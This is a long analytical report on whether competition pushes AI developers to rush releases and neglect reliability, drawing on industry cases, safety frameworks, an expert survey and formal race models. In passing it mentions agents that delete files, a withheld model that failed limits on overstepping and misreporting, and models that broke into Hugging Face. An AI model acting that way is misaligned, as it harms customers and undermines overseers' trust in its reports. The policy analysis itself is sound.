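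OpenAI's rivals did not match its restraint over GPT-6.1. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, although Amodei had called for a slower pace. OpenAI itself stopped only one product, which had failed its tests, and continued to work on the rest. It updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on October 7 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) and published a system card addendum for another GPT-6.1 model, Terra, on October 26 (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

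No published source gives the financial cost of any of these holds. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no figure. Yet GPT-6 Astra came out 27 days after the company announced it was slowing the model down. By withholding GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost several weeks of sales of a better agent and perhaps much of the work that had gone into it. The loss was limited because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still among the leading models. A developer whose current product had fallen badly behind would have lost more by withholding its next one.

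When OpenAI returned after the hold with GPT-6.2 Astra, the model entered Artificial Analysis' general index at 62 points, behind Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, GeekPark reports. This does not show that the hold kept OpenAI out of first place, since GPT-6.1 might not have scored any higher. OpenAI's model was far cheaper, at about $4 per task against $26.54 for Fable 5.2, so it could win customers without leading the ranking. Sales figures for October and November would be better evidence of what rivals gained.

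Apple's rivals gained more clearly. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the new Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models, which made a competitor Apple's supplier. The delay may not have caused this, because Apple would have had difficulty building good models whatever release date it had chosen.

These cases are also weak evidence of how often developers hold back. A company that postpones an agent by three weeks to fix a fault has no reason to announce it, so the public record probably omits most short delays. The record may also overrepresent delays and cancellations that improve a company's reputation. Barez welcomed the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of slowdowns in general, and wanted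 governments to set enforceable limits instead.

### Fixed waiting periods

Voluntarily delaying a release requires managers to decide, each time, that a fault is serious enough to justify losing sales. A fixed waiting period removes part of that decision by requiring the developer to leave a set number of days between finishing a model and using it, whatever rivals do. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies this idea to research inside the company, and a similar rule could apply to public releases.

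A rule that binds every developer would weaken the incentive to rush without changing who is ahead. Suppose company A finishes an agent ten days before company B. If both must wait 14 days, A still launches ten days earlier, and neither can gain by skipping tests during the wait. If only A waits, it launches four days after B. A company that waits alone can therefore lose its lead, which may be why Anthropic described its own rule as an experiment. One formal model predicts that the White House Accord, a possible place for a shared rule, will not slow the race.

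How much a wait slows internal research depends on how much better the new model is, since staff can keep using the old one. If the new model would let them get 10% more done, they lose 1.4 days of work in a 14-day wait. If it would double their output, they lose 14 days. The rule therefore slows research most when a model is a large advance, which is when extra caution is most valuable.

The hardest detail of a waiting period before release is whether it should restart when the developer changes the agent. Suppose testers find on day ten of a 14-day wait that an agent deletes files, and the developer retrains it. If the wait restarts, developers have a reason to leave minor faults unfixed. If it doesn't, customers get a version that has been tested for only four days. A regulator could exempt small repairs from a new wait, but it would need to define a small repair, and developers would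 have an incentive to describe large changes as small ones.

Requiring the same waiting period for every release would also suit some releases badly. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna 15 days after launching them. With a wait as long as the European code's 20 business days of testing, OpenAI would have had to finish that update before it launched the original models. Developers might respond by combining many small changes into a few large ones, which are harder to test. Urgent security fixes would need an exemption.

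Developers that cannot shorten the final 14-day wait could still compete by saving time before it, for example by doing less during training to make the agent careful. Outsiders can check a public launch date, but they would need access to a company's systems to confirm that nobody had used a new model for research too soon. Embedded evaluators could confirm this if the company gave them the right records.

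A waiting period achieves little if nobody tests the model during it, or if the developer can release the model regardless of the results. OpenAI had no fixed waiting period for GPT-6.1, but it had a standard that the model failed. A stronger rule would combine a minimum wait with published limits on overstepping and misreporting, set before testing begins. Under such a rule, outsiders could have compared GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 against the same limits.

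## What developers, experts and buyers say about the pressure

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most serious risks from their models. OpenAI's framework includes a rule for what the company may do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI wrote it before any particular launch was in dispute, while the executives who called for a slower pace in autumn 2026 and the staff who complained about short tests were reacting to events. But companies also write frameworks for regulators and critics, so they may not show how managers make decisions.

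### OpenAI's rule for less careful rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released on April 15, 2025, includes a rule for when another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements".

The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is more specific. The rule covers rival models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area, on three conditions:

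- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". The company therefore thought competition might weaken safeguards, and it planned for that possibility. Fortune (2025) reported that the rule drew criticism when it came out.

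The conditions allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's scored 80, and a rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still be more protective than the rival. The first condition might stop it sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If the rival had already raised the chance of a disaster by five percentage points, another 0.2 points from OpenAI might not seem meaningful. Ten developers that each added 0.2 points on this reasoning would together add two.

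The reasoning behind the rule also applies better to deliberate misuse than to accidents. A criminal who can already get help from a rival's model gains little from a second one, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent little extra harm. But if OpenAI's agent deletes a customer's files, the customer loses just as much whether or not a rival's agent deletes files too. Without OpenAI's agent, some customers would have used a rival's worse one, as OpenAI could point out, but others would have done the work themselves.

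Most reliability failures fall outside the framework because it concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that wipes one company's database does far less damage than that, so OpenAI would not need an exception to launch an agent that makes more ordinary mistakes.

### Whether OpenAI has used the rule

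OpenAI's rule for responding to careless rivals shows that it expects competition to matter, but not that it has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival. Formal use of the rule should be easy to detect, since OpenAI would have to acknowledge it publicly, and none of the sources cited here records such an announcement. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with critical hacking abilities and said it needed stronger safeguards.

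Rivals can influence a decision even when OpenAI does not invoke the rule. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not require OpenAI to make a separate public acknowledgement when the group does this. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches, but it may redact or summarise what it releases.

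A developer can also rewrite its policy instead of using an exception. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI cited the breach and Astra's hacking abilities, and the new version may well be stricter. If the new version drops or loosens the rule about rivals, that change will be better evidence of OpenAI's current thinking than a clause from 2025.

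In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also gave a reason for frequent launches that does not involve rivals, writing that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training. That makes frequent launches possible, but the company could still have saved several improvements for one larger release. Competition is a plausible reason it did not wait.

### Flexible promises at other developers

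Other developers besides OpenAI also take their rivals' conduct into account. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management. They found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

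Most of the companies also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. This wording makes the effect of competition harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether a company kept a promise to consider further testing. They could see a broken promise if the company had committed to four weeks of testing and stopped after two because a rival had launched.

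Stelling and colleagues scored each policy against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54%. Developers have therefore not matched one another's strongest promises, as they might if customers rewarded such promises. However, the scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a vague policy may still test carefully.

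The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The companies may have been responding to competition, or they may have learned that a promise was impractical, but outsiders can't tell which without a published explanation. Few companies have internal checks that might counter commercial pressure, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

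The law may now give developers another reason to stay vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Developers can reduce their legal risk by keeping their promises or by making fewer firm ones. OpenAI has published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and EU law, but it still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

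### How 272 experts rated competition

The largest expert survey on the question is a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

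For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments carry on as usual, and once on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

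| Risk | Average severity, as usual | Chance of catastrophe, as usual | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity but ranked fourth of the five for the chance of catastrophe. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty, with the 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure running from 12.0% to 21.6%.

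Experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, an unusually large reduction compared with other risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk may fall further simply because it started higher, but that doesn't explain this case well, because power centralization started higher and fell less. The experts may have thought that competition is easier to manage than the other dangers. But they received only a brief description of the precautions, so they may have imagined quite different policies.

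The study cannot establish that competition causes careless releases, because the definition given to the experts already included that claim. The experts estimated how much harm such a race would do, and were not asked whether competition might make products more reliable. The definition also combines commercial rivalry with rivalry between states, and much of the harm the experts had in mind is far worse than an agent booking the wrong flight. Systems that fail to perform reliably were a separate category, which did not rank in the top five for severity.

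The ratings also come from a fairly small group, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study AI races may worry about them more than others do. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers when the whole panel chose its three greatest concerns. Only nine participants reported working for a leading AI company, so few are likely to have seen a release decision firsthand.

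Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They found their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose match, since a forecast of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 16.6%.

### Would fear of a disaster keep developers careful?

In their written comments, the experts disagreed about how developers respond to competition. One expert compared AI companies to carmakers and chemical firms, and expected them to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable.

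Another expert thought developers had good reason to be careful. They "will want to avoid an AI Three Mile Island", the expert wrote, because an AI accident comparable to the one at that American nuclear plant in 1979 would turn the public and regulators against them. The expert thought a little coordination would be enough. Developers could form a jointly owned insurance company, use it to set minimum standards and police one another, and work together on safety research. Governments could encourage companies to share incident reports. The expert was less confident about rivalry between countries.

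Coordination matters to this argument because a backlash would hurt careful developers too. Suppose a disaster at any one of five developers would cost each of them $10 billion, and one developer could spend $200 million on tests that reduce the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The tests would save the five developers $500 million on average, but only $100 million of that would go to the developer that paid for them. It would therefore not run them, even though the group would gain. A jointly owned insurer could correct this by charging careless members more.

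The panel's ratings partly support the idea that developers have something to lose. Experts typically rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to AI risks, because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. They rated users and the wider public as even more vulnerable.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 fits both views. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company slowed its work and tightened its monitoring, as a developer worried about a backlash would. But that worry had not led it to prevent the breach. Fear of a public disaster also gives developers little reason to fix small, frequent errors that never make the news.

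After reading the other comments, a third expert concluded that severe harm could begin with developers cutting corners on safety, and raised their scores. Delphi studies are meant to allow such changes of mind, so the final ratings partly reflect which arguments the panel found persuasive.

Saeri and colleagues side with the pessimists. They worry about the mismatch between who bears the burden of caution and who benefits from it. They also worry that competing companies are tempted to replace regulation with voluntary rules that may fail, and cite a 2026 report in Time that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Their argument draws on economic theory and the experts' comments, since the ratings do not measure what any developer did.

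### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says, more cautiously, that companies "may face" a trade-off between speed and safety, and that governments may face a similar one if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions.

The report's discussion of competition gives no estimate of how often developers have shortened tests or how much rivals contributed. The report describes the evidence on the long-term effectiveness of developers' voluntary safety measures as limited, which is a separate question from whether competition weakens those measures. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the launches that OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026.

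These three sources share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, though their shared view may still be right. At least six people worked on both the International AI Safety Report and the Delphi study, and one of them, Malcolm Murray, also co-wrote the SaferAI review.

### What buyers want and what they can see

Buyers could counteract release pressure by refusing to pay for unreliable agents, but they can have trouble telling which ones are reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company comparing those scores would not have noticed the extra errors and might well have chosen the friendlier model.

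Some buyers are also in a hurry. Bengio and colleagues note that organisations' incentives to adopt AI quickly can leave them little opportunity to evaluate its effects. One member of the Delphi panel worried about companies installing models because of big claims about their abilities, without accurately understanding how they work. If customers fear falling behind their own competitors, a developer gains more by launching first, so it faces pressure to release early from customers as well as rivals.

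Even a well-informed buyer may pay little for a modest improvement. Suppose a firm uses an agent to process 10,000 invoices a year. Having a person check an invoice costs $2, correcting an error found that way costs $5, and an error nobody catches costs $200. If checking catches every error, the firm's cheapest options are:

| Agent's error rate | Cost with checking | Cost without checking | Cheaper option |
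|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $21,000 | $40,000 | Check everything |
| 1% | $20,500 | $20,000 | Stop checking |
| 0.1% | $20,050 | $2,000 | Stop checking |

Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% saves the firm only $1,000 a year, because it was already catching the mistakes. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% saves $18,000, because the firm no longer needs the checks and few errors slip through. A developer whose agent is far from reliable enough to run unchecked may therefore earn more by adding features, even if every customer names reliability as the main problem. Once the agent gets close, the same customers give the developer a strong reason to invest in reliability.

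Researchers who survey buyers would miss this difference if they asked only whether reliability matters. They would learn more by asking how many steps buyers let an agent take before a person checks its work, how low the error rate would have to be for them to stop checking, and whether they have rejected or cancelled a product because it failed too often.

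## Models in which racing lowers spending on reliability

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of the pressure that developers and experts describe. These models can show what has to be true for rivalry to make companies cut corners, but not that real companies do so. Most concern a race to build an extremely powerful AI, in which haste risks a disaster for everyone, so they need some adjustment before they apply to agents with less serious failures, such as deleting files or booking the wrong flight.

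### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) sets out the basic model. Several teams compete to be the first to build an AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

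A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between companies that do not hate one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because being first may not be worth much, or because a disaster may threaten an economy the firm cares about.

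Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by going below s − d. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

- if it cuts its safety to just under s − d and wins, it gets about s − d;
- if it loses, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s on average.

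Winning is better when s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake, so it chooses

s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1.

With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.05 the risk rises to 90%, and with a lead of 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. Close races are therefore more dangerous, even when the leader is highly skilled and would prefer to be careful. The leader is under pressure because the follower is willing to cut precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fell behind did tend to choose the unsafe option more often.

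### More teams and more information

Extra teams usually make the race closer. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The table gives the probability of disaster in this case, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
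| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The 0% is a borderline result, since increasing e to 0.6 raises it to 17%. But the risk is lowest in both columns when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell when cutting precautions would win the race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut them, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. AI companies can compare their released models on public benchmarks, so the bottom row probably describes them best.

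The danger also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, making the range of capabilities five times as wide cuts the risk from 42% to about 10%, because skipping precautions then rarely changes who wins. A developer that could save two weeks by dropping tests has a much stronger reason to do so if its nearest rival is ten days behind than if it is six months behind.

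One possible remedy is to make the race less close. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce arbitrarily high safety, because that developer can afford both to win and to be careful.

### Separating the prize from the shared risk

A developer in a race may hurry because it wants the prize, or because other people bear part of the risk it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes.

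Gan's model follows three companies through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research that makes its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a company that moves slowly knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain.

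In the model, a company accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by enough to offset what the company loses by waiting. Under a common rule that slows every company equally, none falls behind, so each loses only 0.25%, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits. A company that slows down alone loses another 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize falls. It also counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, since the other two companies share the danger. It therefore requires a reduction three times as large as its 2.75% loss, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

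| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest continues, but each company counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard is shared, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share. The other figures are Gan's own.

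The two reasons for haste, the contest and the shared hazard, strengthen each other, so the importance of the contest depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39%, and the average is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the more important reason.

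Many of these numbers are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the companies in the model chose that share. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on those inputs and on a common rule that almost stops capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. For some inputs the calibration fails. For example, when the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes companies choose the 50% share.

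The model also predicts that each company puts more of its computing power into capability research as rivals enter, from 11% with two companies to 50% with three and the maximum of 95% with four. Each new company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and a smaller share of the total hazard. The smaller share depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard stays the same when a company joins. If each newcomer adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as the field grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

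### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In the model, such an agreement does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

The audits could still reduce the danger. If they led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4%. Similarly, if an auditor required more tests, an agent developer might do them and then save time on work the auditor did not check.

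One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all three. If only one company adopts the common rule's 0.06% share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%.

### Splitting the industry among more firms

In Gan's model each new company brings its own computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide a fixed pool of resources. They race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

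This is the most direct theoretical support for the claim that competition reduces total spending on care. A possible reason, based on the model of Armstrong and colleagues, is that a team's precautions benefit it only if it wins, and each of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time.

When enough firms compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose a disaster would cost every firm $100 billion, whether or not it had joined the race, and the winner earns $60 billion if there is no disaster. The chance of a disaster is 40% if a particular firm stays out and 42% if it joins. Even if that firm were sure to win, it would expect to lose about $7 billion by joining. But it expects to lose $40 billion if it stays out and about $35 billion if it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning,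 so it joins.

Giving firms more resources always speeds up the race, but in a small field it can also make the race safer. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have room to pursue both speed and safety. In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, by contrast, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize, and they may even speed up.

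### When two rivals can hold back

The companies in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it, so they cannot respond if a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can at top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more capable firm exceeds what safety knowledge can handle. A firm can race by advancing at top speed, or pace itself by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

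Suppose that racing instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth, and that a rival's racing takes away 10. If both race, each gains 10 points. Suppose also that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. The formulas then give three outcomes:

- below 10%, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because each does better by racing;
- between 10% and 20%, both racing and pacing can last, and the firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race regardless;
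- above 20%, pacing can last but constant racing cannot, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, firms may race only because they expect each other to. A firm that slows down, wrongly expecting its rival to do the same, can lose little. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start.

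Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, when firms care more about the future, and when the danger is greater. The fear that restrains these two firms would be weak for everyday reliability failures, because an agent that sometimes deletes a customer's files does not threaten to end the whole industry's profits.

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, which makes pacing harder because a firm can race for months before its rival finds out. By then, the rival may never catch up. At moderate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if rivals can detect racing soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could speed up detection.

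Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because their teams choose only once. A leader who learns that a rival is close knows how many precautions to drop, and nobody can respond afterwards. When firms can respond, each has a reason to keep a tacit agreement, because the other would see a breach and could retaliate. Agent developers release products repeatedly, so the newer model fits them better in this respect.

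### From one winner to repeated releases

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team takes the whole prize, however small its lead. The blog post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts with a similarly simple race, identifies the unrealistic assumptions behind its result and relaxes some of them.

The assumption of a single winner fits agents poorly, because developers replace their agents every few months or more often, and a company that launches second still finds customers. Suppose a developer that comes second loses only a tenth of the prize (e = 0.1). A leader that is 0.05 ahead then chooses a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.05 if coming second were worthless. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

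In the simplest model, a developer has the most to lose from caution when its rivals are close. The smaller value of being first may help explain why OpenAI could still withhold GPT-6.1 Astra despite its close rivals.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe such a market as a perpetual race to stay ahead, with no finish line. They still expect pressure to hurry if being first brings at least a moderate advantage and no company's lead is secure. Early entrants can gain customers who find it hard to switch. A business that has connected one company's agent to its e-mail, files and payment system might well be reluctant to start again with another. But later entrants can learn from the leader's research and from its customers' reactions, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first.

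*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI that may be unsafe. An advantage for the first firm can lead to premature deployment, especially when rivals use similar technology. But competition may also make a firm wait too long, because it can learn from a rival's experiments at no cost. A company developing agents, for example, might let a competitor discover which tasks go wrong.

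### Small failures and later repairs

The race models also assume that a failure is a disaster for everyone. When an agent fails its developer's own customers, the developer bears more of the harm, and the closest case in Gan's model is the one where each company counts all the hazard it adds. In that case, competition still makes companies move faster than they would under a common rule, but much more slowly than in the full race. When the harm falls on outsiders, a company may count even less than the third of the hazard that Gan assumes.

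Customers are almost absent from these models. In Gan's, they use part of the companies' computing power, but the companies' calculations leave out what they pay, so no company loses sales by neglecting them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many ordinary accidents, even as they neglect possible catastrophes. A company that stopped its AI models from inventing facts, for example, would gain a substantial advantage over its rivals.

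Developers in these models cannot repair a product after launch. A disaster ends the game, so later care is worthless. The models therefore leave out products that are launched first and repaired later, such as OpenAI's Atlas browser. Except for irreversible failures, they cannot show whether early release reduces spending on reliability over an agent's lifetime.

The models also differ in what a company decides. Those of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let companies choose how careful to be. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, and Fudenberg and Koh fix the speed at which safety knowledge grows. In those last two models, racing reduces the time available for safety work without any company cutting its safety budget. Gan's racing companies do 18 months of safety research before the dangerous period ends, compared with 69 months under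 the common rule. Agent developers may face a similar time limit when they test long tasks.

### How companies could change the game

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, accept that competition can make companies less careful, but argue that the incentives can be changed. They treat the problem as a game in which each company chooses whether to develop its products responsibly. The invented payoffs below are for one of two rival companies.

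| | Rival tests fully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 10 | 2 |
| Company rushes | 12 | 4 |

The company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. If both rush, each gets 4, though each could have had 10.

Now suppose that customers or courts punish a company that rushes past a careful rival, so that it gets 9 instead of 12. Testing becomes the better choice if the company expects its rival to test too. If p is the probability that the rival tests, testing pays when

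10p + 2(1 − p) > 9p + 4(1 − p),

which is true when p is more than two thirds. A modest penalty therefore makes trust valuable, where before no amount of trust would have helped. Askell and colleagues identify five changes that favour cooperation. In the table, they correspond to raising the 10 or the 2, lowering the 12 or the 4, and making each company more confident that the other will cooperate.

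They point out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early but do not generally compete by abandoning safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. AI companies could agree on a minimum level of care and still compete on everything else.

Repeated releases should make such an agreement easier to keep. If a company breaks it in March, a rival may do the same in April, whereas in a one-time race the rival has no later release in which to respond. Askell and colleagues therefore think models of a single decision tend to be too pessimistic about cooperation. They also acknowledge that their own model is simple, since real companies can be careful to different degrees and may neglect safety unintentionally.

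Companies can respond to a breach only if they notice it, and much of a rival's testing is hidden from them. American nuclear operators and chemical companies have tried to solve this problem by regulating themselves. The nuclear operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants, and the chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties. An AI company caught testing less than it had promised would mainly risk its reputation, because the White House Accord sets no penalties.

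## Models in which competition raises spending on reliability

In the race models, a company that neglects its customers loses no sales, whereas economists who study product quality usually assume that customers leave a seller whose product fails them. Vipra and Korinek (2023) apply this reasoning to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, arguing that developers in a concentrated market have less incentive to invest in quality because customers cannot easily switch. But they also warn that competition may lead developers to skimp on safety research and deploy products faster. Both concerns can be right if competition makes companies prevent some kinds of failure and neglect others.

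### Competition among firms that use the same model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how much competing firms would spend on preventing errors. Tsoy assumes that one provider supplies a language model to several firms, which use it in rival products. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies, and an agency's reputation would suffer if its customer-service chatbot gave unqualified legal advice to someone asking about cancelling a booking.

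The provider and the firms make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm negotiates the fee it will pay.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms choose how much to sell.

Safety training reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per sale is

a + b/n^β

where n is the number of training examples, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β sets how quickly those costs fall. If β is 0.5, a firm needs four times as many examples to halve its avoidable accident costs, and 16 times as many to cut them to a quarter.

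A firm keeps adding examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. If each example costs λ, the firm stops at

n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A measures how much the firm's profit rises when its cost per sale falls. Competition affects the amount of training through A.

The simplest case has two firms. Let g measure how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones. When one firm reduces its cost per sale, the gains are:

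- to that firm: 4/((2 + g)(4 − g²));
- to the industry as a whole: 2/(2 + g)²;
- to the industry and its customers together: (3 + g)/(2 + g)².

The unit is the size of the market times (1 − c), where c is the cost per sale with perfect training and 1 is the most any customer would pay.

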